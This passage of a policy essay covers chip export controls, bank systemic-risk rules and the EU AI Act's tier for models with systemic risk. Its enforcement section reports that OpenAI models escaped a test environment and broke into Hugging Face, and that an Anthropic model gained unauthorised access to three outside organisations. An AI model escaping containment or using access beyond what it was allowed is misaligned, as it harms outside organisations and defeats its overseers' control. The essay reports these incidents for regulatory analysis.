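Congress is trying to make part of the policy harder to reverse. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). H200 sales could continue case by case. Nvidia and AMD lobbied the administration to soften or remove the provisions (Mills, 2026, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*). The House still included the act in its annual defence bill in December, along with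 the Chip Security Act and the Match Act, which aims to bring allies' controls on chipmaking machines into line with American ones. Citing Bloomberg, AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) reported on December 8 that Congress was on course to pass them within days.

### Smuggling

The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China the year before, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The wide range shows how little officials know about the smuggling. If they were all H100s in one place, 140,000 chips could carry out four of the training runs described above at once. In practice, smugglers sell to many buyers, which makes the chips less useful for training one very large model.

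In December 2025, the Justice Department announced that a Texas company had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, some labeled with the name of a fictitious manufacturer. On the same day, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to China.

Nvidia had long played down chip smuggling. On December 3, 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged for the first time that smugglers had taken its advanced chips to China (NPR, 2026, *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*). Senators from both parties asked about the company's sales to Megaspeed, a firm based in Singapore (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the rules (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national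 security*). In a private interview with House investigators that week, he had said "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times, by the committees' count (PBS News, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall*). The hearings confirmed that smuggling happens but gave no good measure of its scale.

Mollman reports that lawmakers also worry about remote access. A Chinese company can rent time on chips in another country, so no hardware enters China for customs officers to find.

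As introduced in 2025, the Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have a way of confirming their location. One method is to time a chip's reply to a trusted server. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. In August 2025 Nvidia's security chief argued against building remote shut-off switches into chips, citing the Clipper chip as a warning. The comparison is fair for a switch that an attacker could learn to use, but much less so for a location check that cannot read data or turn anything off.

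### How far behind are Chinese models?

The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a gap of between 4 and 14 months. In December 2026 the best open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, were Chinese but remained some months behind the best commercially available American models. Counting American companies' unreleased models makes the gap wider.

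Chips appear to be part of the reason. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. Still, the lag is shorter than the difference in computing power alone would suggest. In 2025 Epoch AI found that the United States had about five times China's share of the AI supercomputing capacity it could identify. If the computing power needed for a given result halves every eight months, as researchers estimated for language models in 2024, a fivefold disadvantage should mean a delay of about 19 months. Chinese developers have probably made up some of this disadvantage by concentrating their chips on fewer projects, renting or smuggling others, and learning from American models and published research. The calculation is crude, and nobody can observe how large the gap would have been without controls.

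### Buying time or building a rival

Supporters of the controls think even a short delay is valuable. In the PHP case, defenders needed about two months between finding the first flaw and releasing the fix. Anthropic and OpenAI need a lead of roughly seven months, until about mid-2027, to replace their own vulnerable encryption. A delay only helps if defenders act during it, and most organisations will take longer than Anthropic and OpenAI, which are two of the world's best-funded AI companies.

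Opponents answer that controls cost American companies money they could spend on research, and give Chinese customers a reason to buy from Huawei and other domestic suppliers. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found in 2024 that US export controls on Chinese firms had reduced the stock market value of those firms' American suppliers by about $130 billion. In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the chip controls a failure and said that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent to 50 per cent. Nvidia has an interest in that conclusion, but it did lose sales in China.

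China had been subsidising its own chip industry since at least 2014, so it would have tried to replace Nvidia anyway. The controls gave Chinese chipmakers a protected market but denied them the best manufacturing machines. In June 2025 a US official told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, though other analysts thought it could make several times as many. Nvidia was selling millions. Restricting the machines seems easier to defend than restricting chips alone, because customers who can't buy chips have a strong reason to make their own.

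### Copies and objects

People evaded the export controls on both encryption and AI chips, but evasion undermined the encryption controls more. Once the encryption program PGP had left the United States, anyone could copy it for free. Smugglers have to buy, hide and ship every chip, so chip controls still limit the total even when many get through. Officials can therefore tolerate some failure when they control an object, but not when they control a file, where they may end up restricting mainly the people who obey the law.

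Chip controls can limit how many AI models a country trains and how widely it runs them, but a finished model can spread as easily as PGP did. Governments that want to keep a model's abilities from foreigners therefore have to act before release and protect the weights from theft. If they also require developers to offer a weaker version abroad, they should plan how to retire it, because export-grade encryption remained a danger long after it stopped serving a purpose.

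## Banks whose failure would spread

Since the 2008 financial crisis, regulators have put extra rules on the largest banks because when one of them fails, people who never dealt with it can lose their jobs and savings. The rules let these banks keep taking risks, but require them to be able to withstand larger losses than other banks and to plan for their own collapse.

### How one failure spread in 2008

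The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on September 15, 2008, owing more than $600 billion. A money market fund that had lent to Lehman could not repay its own investors in full. Investors then pulled out of similar funds, and companies that relied on those funds for short-term loans struggled to find cash. On September 16, the US government rescued AIG, an insurer that had promised to cover other firms' losses on mortgage investments and could not pay.

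A bank's shareholders can lose only what they invested, so they have little reason to count the damage its failure would do to everyone else. Economists call such a cost to outsiders an externality. According to the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks*, part of the international standards agreed by bank supervisors, a choice can be rational for each bank and still bad for the system.

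Lenders might restrain a bank by charging more when it takes risks, but not if they expect a rescue. The economist Darrell Duffie argues that before 2008 creditors lent to the largest firms very cheaply because they believed the government would not let them fail. Suppose a bank has a 2 per cent chance of becoming insolvent within a year, and its lenders would then lose half their money without a rescue. They would want about 1 percentage point of extra interest. If they think a rescue is 95 per cent likely, 0.05 points is enough. On €500 billion of debt, the bank saves €4.75 billion a year. This saving, known as the "too big to fail" subsidy, rewards banks for growing, although it costs taxpayers nothing in most years.

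### Scoring a bank

A bank's capital is what its owners would have left if it paid all its debts. A bank with assets of 100 and debts of 95 has capital of 5, so it can lose 5 before its lenders lose anything. Regulators set minimum capital as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total in which a risky loan counts for more than a government bond. The Basel Committee asks banks it considers globally systemically important to hold extra capital.

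The committee deliberately measures how much damage a bank's failure would do and ignores how likely the failure is. It compares each bank with a sample that includes the 75 largest in the world. For each indicator, such as payments handled,

score = 10,000 × the bank's amount ÷ the total for all banks in the sample

A bank with 3 per cent of the total scores 300 basis points (hundredths of a per cent). The committee averages the indicators within each of five categories, then averages the five category scores. Here are the scores of an invented bank.

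| Category | What it covers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Loans, investments and other exposures | 200 |
| Cross-border activity | Claims on foreigners and debts to them | 250 |
| Interconnectedness | Lending to and borrowing from other financial firms, and securities the bank has issued | 300 |
| Substitutability | Services that customers would struggle to replace, such as payments and the safekeeping of investments | 700, cut to 500 |
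| Complexity | Derivatives, assets that are hard to value, and securities for trading | 350 |

The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)* gives the sample's total exposures at the end of 2024 as €112,282 billion, so this bank's score of 200 for size means exposures of about €2,246 billion. The same page gives 500 as the maximum score for substitutability. The bank's overall score is therefore (200 + 250 + 300 + 500 + 350) ÷ 5 = 320. This score determines the bank's "bucket", which determines its surcharge. Yicai Global's *FSB Keeps China's Five Large State-Owned Banks in Same Buckets* (2026) reports how many banks were in each bucket in November 2026.

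| Overall score | Extra capital, as a share of risk-weighted assets | Banks in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 130–229 | 1.0% | 16 |
| 230–329 | 1.5% | 7 |
| 330–429 | 2.0% | 5 |
| 430–529 | 2.5% | 1 (JPMorgan Chase) |
| 530–629 | 3.5% | 0 |

If the invented bank has risk-weighted assets of €1,000 billion, it needs €15 billion of extra capital. Without the cap, it would have scored 360 and needed €20 billion. The committee added the cap because this category was having a larger effect than intended on banks that dominate payments and safekeeping, but those are the banks whose customers would have the most trouble finding a replacement.

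Ten more points would also require this bank to hold another €5 billion in capital, so it has a reason to stay just below 330. Some large banks shrink briefly at the end of the year, when supervisors measure them, and in 2024 the committee proposed using averages over the year instead. The committee deliberately left the top bucket empty. If a bank enters it, according to the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* (2013), the committee will add another at 4.5 per cent, so that further growth can always raise a bank's capital requirement.

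The Federal Reserve set the American surcharges, most of which are higher, by comparing expected damage. A bank whose failure would do five times as much harm as another's should hold enough capital to be a fifth as likely to fail. A bank that finds this too expensive can make itself less important, for example by selling a business. Regulators don't have to decide which of its activities are too dangerous.

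### Rehearsing a failure

In a stress test, regulators calculate what an imaginary recession would do to each bank's capital. The Federal Reserve ran its first in 2009 on 19 banks and told ten of them to raise a combined $75 billion. It now uses the results to set each bank's capital requirement. If the invented bank has capital of 13 per cent of its risk-weighted assets, and the test predicts a fall to 9 per cent, American rules would require it to hold 10 per cent: the basic minimum of 4.5, another 4 for the predicted fall, and its surcharge of 1.5. It would have 3 points to spare, but regulators would restrict its dividends and bonuses if its capital fell below 10 per cent.

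A resolution plan, or "living will", sets out how to close or break up a bank without a public rescue and without interrupting the services that others depend on. In 2016 American regulators rejected the plans of five of the country's eight most important banks. The largest banks must also issue debt that regulators can convert into shares. If a bank has capital of 10 and convertible debt of 10, and loses 12, its shareholders lose everything and the debtholders lose 2. Regulators turn the remaining 8 of debt into new capital, and the bank can open the next morning under new owners.

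The biggest test of these plans so far came in March 2023, when depositors fled Credit Suisse, one of the banks on the global list. The bank met its capital requirements, and the Swiss authorities had a resolution plan ready, but they feared that carrying it out would spread the panic. They arranged for UBS to take over Credit Suisse instead, with a state guarantee against some of the losses. Customers kept their money and the bank's payments went through, but the takeover left Switzerland with one even larger bank.

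### What the extra capital achieved

Higher capital makes crises rarer but may make loans more expensive. The Basel Committee's *BCBS Report on An assessment of the long-term economic impact* (2010) compared the two effects by their impact on national output. Its central estimates were that a banking crisis eventually costs 63 per cent of a year's output, and that each extra percentage point of capital lowers output by 0.09 per cent. An extra point is therefore worthwhile if it cuts the yearly chance of a crisis by more than 0.09 ÷ 63, or about one seventh of a percentage point. Going from one crisis every 25 years to one every 26 would be enough. Nobody could detect a change that small in the historical record, which is one reason people still disagree about how much capital banks should hold.

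The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators from 24 countries and jurisdictions, used the same method to judge the package of rules for important banks. Its draft report, *Evaluation of the effects of too-big-to-fail reforms* (2020), put the benefit at 0.30 per cent of output and the cost at 0.09 per cent. The important banks lost market share at home, but other lenders made up the difference and total credit kept pace with the economy. The final report, FSB (2021), concluded that the reforms had reduced moral hazard and systemic risk "without material side-effects". The regulators were assessing their own work, though six outside academics advised them, and they admitted that they could not always separate the effect of the rules from that of low interest rates and other reforms. But the draft also found that the average global bank still had over a thousand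 subsidiaries in more than 40 jurisdictions, and that important banks could still borrow more cheaply than others, by at least as much as before the crisis.

A later study, *The Decline of Too Big to Fail* (Berndt, Duffie and Zhu, 2025), found more progress on the subsidy. It used market prices to estimate investors' expectations for six large American banks. According to the American Economic Association's summary, *Still too big to fail* (2025), prices before the crisis implied about a 5 per cent chance that the government would let such a bank fail, and afterwards as much as 20 per cent. After allowing for the risk of insolvency, the banks' market borrowing became roughly 170 per cent more expensive. Even so, the model's average estimate of the chance of a rescue was about 87 per cent, so investors still mostly expect to be repaid. However, *Reconsidering Too Big to Fail*, from the American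 Action Forum, a think tank, reviewed attempts to measure the subsidy and found potential weaknesses in every one.

Some of the risk has moved outside banks. The FSB's *Press Releases* put the assets of non-bank finance, which includes investment funds, insurers and private lenders, at $256.8 trillion in 2024, growing twice as fast as bank assets. Much of this growth is unrelated to bank rules, since pension savings would have grown anyway. But when a bank passes a loan to a fund that holds less capital and reports less to regulators, the risk may remain and be harder to see.

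### How the rules wore away

After the crisis, Congress let the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of US regulators, designate firms other than banks for stricter supervision. In 2014 it designated MetLife, the country's largest life insurer, and MetLife sued. In March 2016 a federal judge overturned the decision because the council had not assessed how likely MetLife was to get into trouble, though its own guidance required it to, and had refused to consider what designation would cost the company.

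The first objection conflicts with the Basel score, which deliberately leaves out the likelihood of failure. Supporters of designation can say that nobody predicted AIG's collapse. MetLife's side can answer that ignoring likelihood gives a company no credit for being careful. The government dropped its appeal in 2018, and by October of that year the council had also released AIG, Prudential and GE Capital. GE Capital had sold most of its business to get off the list, which is what designation was supposed to encourage. Mehta (2026) notes in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that the council tightened its designation rules in 2023 and proposed in 2026 to reverse part of the change.

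The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 applied stricter standards to banks with at least $50 billion of assets. Congress raised that threshold to $250 billion in 2018 and let the Federal Reserve decide what to require of banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion, and in 2019 the Federal Reserve loosened the requirements for those banks.

Silicon Valley Bank had $209 billion of assets at the end of 2022, and Congress had thought banks of that size didn't need the strictest rules. It had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On March 9, 2023, depositors withdrew $42 billion. They asked for another $100 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank. The government then protected every deposit, including those far above the insurance limit, because it judged that the failure threatened the whole system.

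People still disagree about whether the looser rules caused the collapse. The Federal Reserve's review, led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision, concluded that they had contributed. It estimated that in December 2022 the bank would have fallen about 9 per cent short of the old requirement for easily sold assets. Randal Quarles, who held Barr's post when the Federal Reserve loosened the rules, denied that the looser rules had played a part. The stress tests of the time assumed a recession with falling interest rates, in which the bank's bonds would have gained value, so the bank might well have passed. Supervisors had left 31 problems unresolved when the bank failed. Tighter rules would probably have given it more room for error, but there is stronger evidence that supervisors were too slow to act on what they knew.

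US regulators loosened the rules further in November 2025, when they relaxed the leverage ratio, which compares capital with total assets regardless of risk, for the eight most important banks. They estimated that this lowered the parent companies' capital requirements by less than 2 per cent, but cut those of the subsidiaries that take deposits by more than $200 billion. Supporters said that the old ratio discouraged banks from holding government bonds, which are very safe. Critics answered that depositors would need the capital to be in the subsidiaries. In March 2026 the regulators proposed new risk weights and a revised surcharge, which together would lower the largest banks' requirements by around 5 per cent, whereas their predecessors' 2023 plan would have raised them by about 19 per cent.

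### When many people depend on one model

European law also puts extra duties on AI models that it classes as posing systemic risk. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, argue that it defines the term too narrowly, because it looks for the risk in the abilities of the most advanced models. Research on finance has concentrated on how institutions affect one another. A modest model that runs inside many hospitals could do more widespread damage than a powerful one that few people use. They describe four levels at which failures can become systemic:

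- One model: many organisations rely on the same model, so its errors appear everywhere together.
- Several models: different models share training data or designs and fail in the same way, as when trading programs all sell at once.
- A model in a platform: a social network's recommendations, for example, feed on the reactions that they provoke.
- A model in an institution: police forces or courts build a model's bias into their routine decisions.

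Suppose ten lenders each use their own model, and each model wrongly refuses one creditworthy applicant in 20. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten refuse the same creditworthy applicant is about one in ten trillion. If all ten use the same model, one creditworthy applicant in 20 can't borrow from any of them. The average error rate is the same in both cases, so testing each lender separately would not reveal the difference.

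Customers of the same AI model share a weakness, like the many banks that held similar mortgage investments in 2007. They aren't linked by debts, which carried Lehman's losses to the firms it owed. Unlike with the bad mortgages, a developer that finds a flaw in its model can correct it for every customer at once, and a single well-tested model may be safer than ten poor ones. The danger depends on how quickly customers could switch to something else, which the Basel Committee's substitutability category tries to measure.

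Hacker and colleagues test their definition on discrimination, false statements and environmental damage. If all of these can be systemic, a regulator may struggle to say which harms are not. The Basel score is crude, but a bank can calculate it in advance. A similar score for AI could include a developer's share of use in hospitals, banks and government, and how long its customers would need to replace it. Nobody collects those figures yet, and Mehta points out that bank regulators took decades to build the reporting that their own figures depend on.

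### What an AI developer could hold instead of capital

Mehta proposes to adapt the bank rules to models that developers use inside their own companies, which are often more capable than those on sale and which few laws cover. Developers would report dangerous findings to a government coordinator, which would look for patterns across companies, such as one trick that defeats the misuse protections of two different developers. The system would also replace capital with "buffers" of testing, isolation and delay. One of the measures that set their size is

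effective compute-at-risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the highest level yet seen in the industry. A model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, with autonomy of 0.8 and reach of 0.5, would score 4 × 10²⁵. If the developer confined it to a small research team and cut its reach to 0.05, the score would fall to a tenth of that. (Mehta would set a minimum for reach, since a developer can connect a model to other systems quickly.)

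A second measure counts hours of expert testing, weighted by the testers' independence and access. In Mehta's provisional weights, 1,000 hours of fully independent testing count in full if the testers can examine the model's internals, but count as 200 if they can only send it questions. A third measure scores how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. Developers would have to slow down, isolate or audit a model that did badly. The rules would tighten for everyone when capabilities were rising fast, and the most important developers would face the strictest requirements, as the most important banks do.

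The measures would be easy to manipulate. Banks lowered their capital requirements by choosing favourable assumptions about risk, until the Basel Committee ruled that a bank's own calculation of its risk-weighted assets could not fall below 72.5 per cent of the standard calculation. AI has no standard calculation, and a developer could argue for an autonomy score of 0.6 as plausibly as 0.8. Mehta wants published scoring tables and outside audits to limit this. People who fear too much control object that a government could use the reports to spy on developers or punish those it dislikes. Mehta takes this objection seriously, and the proposed safeguards include strict limits on the use of the data and a law that expires unless the legislature renews it.

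A deeper difference is also that a euro of capital covers a euro of loss, whatever caused it, while 1,000 hours of testing absorb none of the damage once a dangerous model has escaped. Mehta acknowledges that AI has no balance sheet to audit, no market prices that would show trouble early and no central bank to step in afterwards, and that the ratios could give false assurance.

The best substitute for capital depends on the kind of failure. If victims need compensation, the best substitute is money, which the insurance mutual that Trout proposes would supply. If a model that hospitals rely on has to go offline, the best substitute is spare computing capacity and an older, tested model that can take over. If someone steals a model and publishes it, nothing a developer holds in reserve will undo the harm, so protection depends entirely on security beforehand.

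Living wills and stress tests may therefore carry over better than capital ratios. A developer's living will could set out how to withdraw a model within hours, who would keep essential customers running, and who would guard the model's files if the company went bankrupt. Regulators could test the plan by staging a theft and timing how long staff took to notice, much like the exercises Mehta suggests. They could start before agreeing on how to measure a model's danger. They should expect to send the first plans back, as bank regulators did in 2016, and in a real emergency a government may prefer to improvise instead of following them.

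## The European Union's rules for AI models with systemic risk

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on August 1, 2024, relies mainly on the amount of computation used to train an AI model to identify which models need extra rules. Bank regulators, by contrast, score a large bank on several measures of the damage its failure would do. Developers of the identified AI models don't need permission to sell them, but they must test them, limit the risks and report accidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine developers who don't.

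### From uses to models

Most of the Act concerns what people do with AI. It bans a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. It permits but regulates a longer list of high-risk uses, including screening job applicants and deciding who gets a loan. Companies that sell high-risk systems must document them, manage their risks and make sure a person can oversee them.

Legislators were still negotiating the AI Act when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Nobody could list all of ChatGPT's uses in advance, so the legislators added rules for general-purpose models themselves. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* gives the Commission's working test, which covers models that can generate language and took more than 10²³ FLOP to train. Their developers must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary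 of the training material, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

Models with systemic risk are subject to further duties. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* includes the legal definition of that risk. The risk must come specifically from "high-impact capabilities", which are abilities at least equal to those of the most advanced models. It must significantly affect the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they could foreseeably harm health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. It must also be able to spread widely through the businesses that build on the models. Hacker and colleagues object that this definition is narrower than the notion of systemic risk in finance.

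The European Commission's *Article 51* sets out two ways to classify a model as having systemic risk. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. One criterion is reach, which the law presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

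A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. When it does, it can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but it must prove this. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), the argument must rest on what the model can do. If the Commission itself designated the model as posing systemic risk, the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons.

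### Working out the number

By the rule of thumb of six operations per adjustable value (parameter) per word fragment (token), training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes

6 × (400 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is 3.6 times the threshold, so the developer would have to notify the Commission. The example is close to the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024. To keep a model of that size below the threshold, its developer would have to stop training at about 4.2 trillion tokens, which would make the model worse.

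The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that most companies that adapt someone else's model don't take on the developer's duties. A company takes them on only if its adaptation uses more than a third of the original training compute, which is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in this example.

Legislators had good reasons to use compute. A developer can calculate it before training starts, an outsider can roughly check it from the number of chips and how long they ran, and more compute had reliably produced more capable models. In late 2023 the legislators agreed on a threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a tenth of the figure that American states later chose. Outside estimates put only one or two models above it at the time, but by mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified more than 30.

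Compute has since become a worse guide to capability, partly because training methods keep improving. Researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months. At that rate, a result that took 10²⁵ FLOP when the Act entered into force would take about 9 × 10²³ by December 2026, less than a tenth of the threshold.

Models can also gain ability after training, through computing that does not count as training compute. A model that writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning about a hard problem, instead of 1,000, uses roughly 100 times as much computing and may solve it when it otherwise would not.

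Distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one's answers, creates another gap. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model writes a trillion tokens of answers and a developer trains an 8-billion-parameter model on them. Writing the answers takes 8 × 10²³ FLOP, at about two operations per parameter per token, and training the small model takes another 0.5 × 10²³. If regulators don't count the large model's own training, the total is again less than a tenth of the threshold, though the small model may have learned much of the large one's skill. Technology's Legal Edge reports that smaller variants of a general-purpose model still count as general-purpose, but that status alone brings only the lighter duties.

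The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, but it isn't obvious whether to raise or lower it. Better training methods are a reason to lower it, since dangerous abilities now take less compute. The growth of the largest training runs is a reason to raise it, because the Act is aimed at the most advanced models and many ordinary ones now exceed 10²⁵ operations. But raising it could remove some models from the tier that are as dangerous as they were before.

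These flaws matter less because the threshold determines only who has to do the testing, not whether a company can sell its model. A developer of a harmless model above the threshold loses some time and money. If somebody notices a dangerous model below it, the Commission can designate that model too.

### What developers in the tier must do

The Act states the duties in a few lines, and a voluntary Code of Practice supplies the details. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Developers who don't follow it must show the Commission that they have other adequate means of complying, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 55*.

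Under the Code's safety chapter, a developer first writes a framework stating how much risk it will accept and what it will do as its models approach that limit. The developer must consider at least four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control over a model; and large-scale manipulation of people.

The developer then evaluates each model. Article 55 requires state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The Code also normally requires independent outside evaluators to take part. A developer can proceed without them if the model is about as safe as one that has already passed, or if the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

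The developer then estimates how likely and severe each harm is and compares the result with its own limits, leaving a margin for error. If the risk is too high, the developer must add protections, restrict the model or withhold it. It explains its reasoning in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, normally by the time the model goes on sale. Unlike a new drug, which needs the FDA's approval, the model can go on sale without the office's approval.

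Developers must also report serious incidents without undue delay. Under the Code, they have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Each period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved.

The last duty is to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection, as Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) summarises it. Signatories of the Code commit to protecting a model's weights from at least criminal hackers and disloyal employees.

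The rules rely heavily on developers' honesty, since developers set their own limits and report their own results. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a November 2026 letter in which three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers asked EU leaders to build the capacity to check developers' claims about compute and test results.

Twenty-six companies had signed the Code by August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and no large Chinese developer had signed. Google signed despite warning that the rules could slow the development of AI in Europe. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The Code does go beyond the Act on outside evaluators, since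 the Act allows purely internal testing, but Meta must comply with the Act whether or not it signs the Code.

### The first four months of enforcement

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand information, test a model itself and order a developer to reduce a risk. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. In September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could also restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

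On August 24, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, which included extra questions for developers in the systemic-risk tier (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies received one, according to Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. The European Commission's *Article 91* provides for fines if the answers are incorrect, incomplete or misleading.

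Two accidents from the summer have been the hardest test of the rules. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies had signed the Code, which evidently was not enough to prevent such accidents, though the Commission could not punish anyone at the time.

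OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). In November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies, which could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

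The Commission may find that the law doesn't cover these accidents. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and Constantin reports that lawyers think this exclusion covers testing. But Article 55 requires developers to assess systemic risks that stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. According to Stanciuc's report, the accidents could therefore count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

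The exemption is meant to let researchers experiment without consulting a regulator, and a broad reading of Article 55 would reduce that freedom. But if the lawyers are right, the law is weakest when a developer is running its newest model and knows least about it. Legislators could close that gap by requiring developers to contain and report dangerous tests, which would not affect most research.

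The Commission also has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026)), about one for each company that received a request. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* puts the total number of people working on AI safety there at 40. The campaign group Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 supervisors for general-purpose models by 2030 (Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Sixty outside experts also advise the Commission (European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026)). On October 9 they held a special meeting about models escaping control (European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*).

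### What the digital omnibus changed

While the Commission was preparing to enforce the model rules, legislators were loosening other parts of the Act. The "digital omnibus", *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), became law in July 2026. Its preamble says the Act had caused "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected", because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. Companies faced deadlines before they had detailed guidance on how to comply. The first companies to bring a new type of medical device to the FDA had much the same problem.

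The omnibus postponed rules for high-risk uses that were due to apply in August 2026. From December 2, 2027, for example, some organisations will have to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. The omnibus also softened a duty to ensure that staff understand AI, and extended concessions for small firms to somewhat larger ones.

It tightened the Act in one respect, by banning the sale of AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban also covers systems that lack reasonable safeguards and can foreseeably be made to produce such material. The threshold for the systemic-risk tier stayed at 10²⁵ FLOP, and Lawfare noted that the proposed delay did not directly affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

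### Does the tier hold back European AI?

Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, made the best-known criticism in his 2024 report on European competitiveness. He argued that EU technology laws too often dictate business practices in advance. One of his examples was the compute threshold, which some leading models already exceeded. In July 2025 more than 40 European chief executives, including those of Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main duties. That September Draghi called for a pause in the high-risk rules, but said the Act's first rules had taken effect without major complications.

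Critics also point to products that reached Europe late. Google's Bard chatbot arrived in July 2023, about four months after its American and British launch, and Meta's AI assistant arrived in March 2025, about 18 months after its American one. Questions from the Irish privacy regulator contributed to both delays. Apple blamed EU competition law when it held back AI features for iPhones. All three delays ended before the systemic-risk duties began in August 2025, so those duties can't have caused them directly. But a company deciding whether to launch in Europe has to consider all the EU's laws.

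Europe's shortage of leading models also began before the tier existed. Stanford University's AI Index counted 40 notable models from American institutions in 2024 and three from European ones. Investors might have anticipated the rules, but differences in money, computing power and talent seem more likely to explain most of a gap that large.

Estimates of compliance cost are of little use for judging the systemic-risk tier. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, estimated that the draft Act would cost €31 billion over five years. Researchers who had studied the costs for the Commission replied that such figures were exaggerated, partly because many companies already did some of what the Act would require. Both sides were discussing high-risk uses, since the draft had no tier for general-purpose models.

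The cost of complying probably depends little on a model's size, so it burdens small developers most. If testing and paperwork cost €30 million, they would add 3 per cent to the cost of a €1 billion model and 30 per cent to that of a €100 million one.

Defenders reply that the tier reaches only a handful of rich companies, which was truer in 2023 than it is now. An H100 chip running at 40 per cent of its top speed needs about 7 million hours to reach the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, which costs $14 million at $2 an hour. A well-funded start-up can afford this, although staff and failed experiments would add a lot. The Commission could spare such companies by raising the threshold and designating the few smaller models it considers risky.

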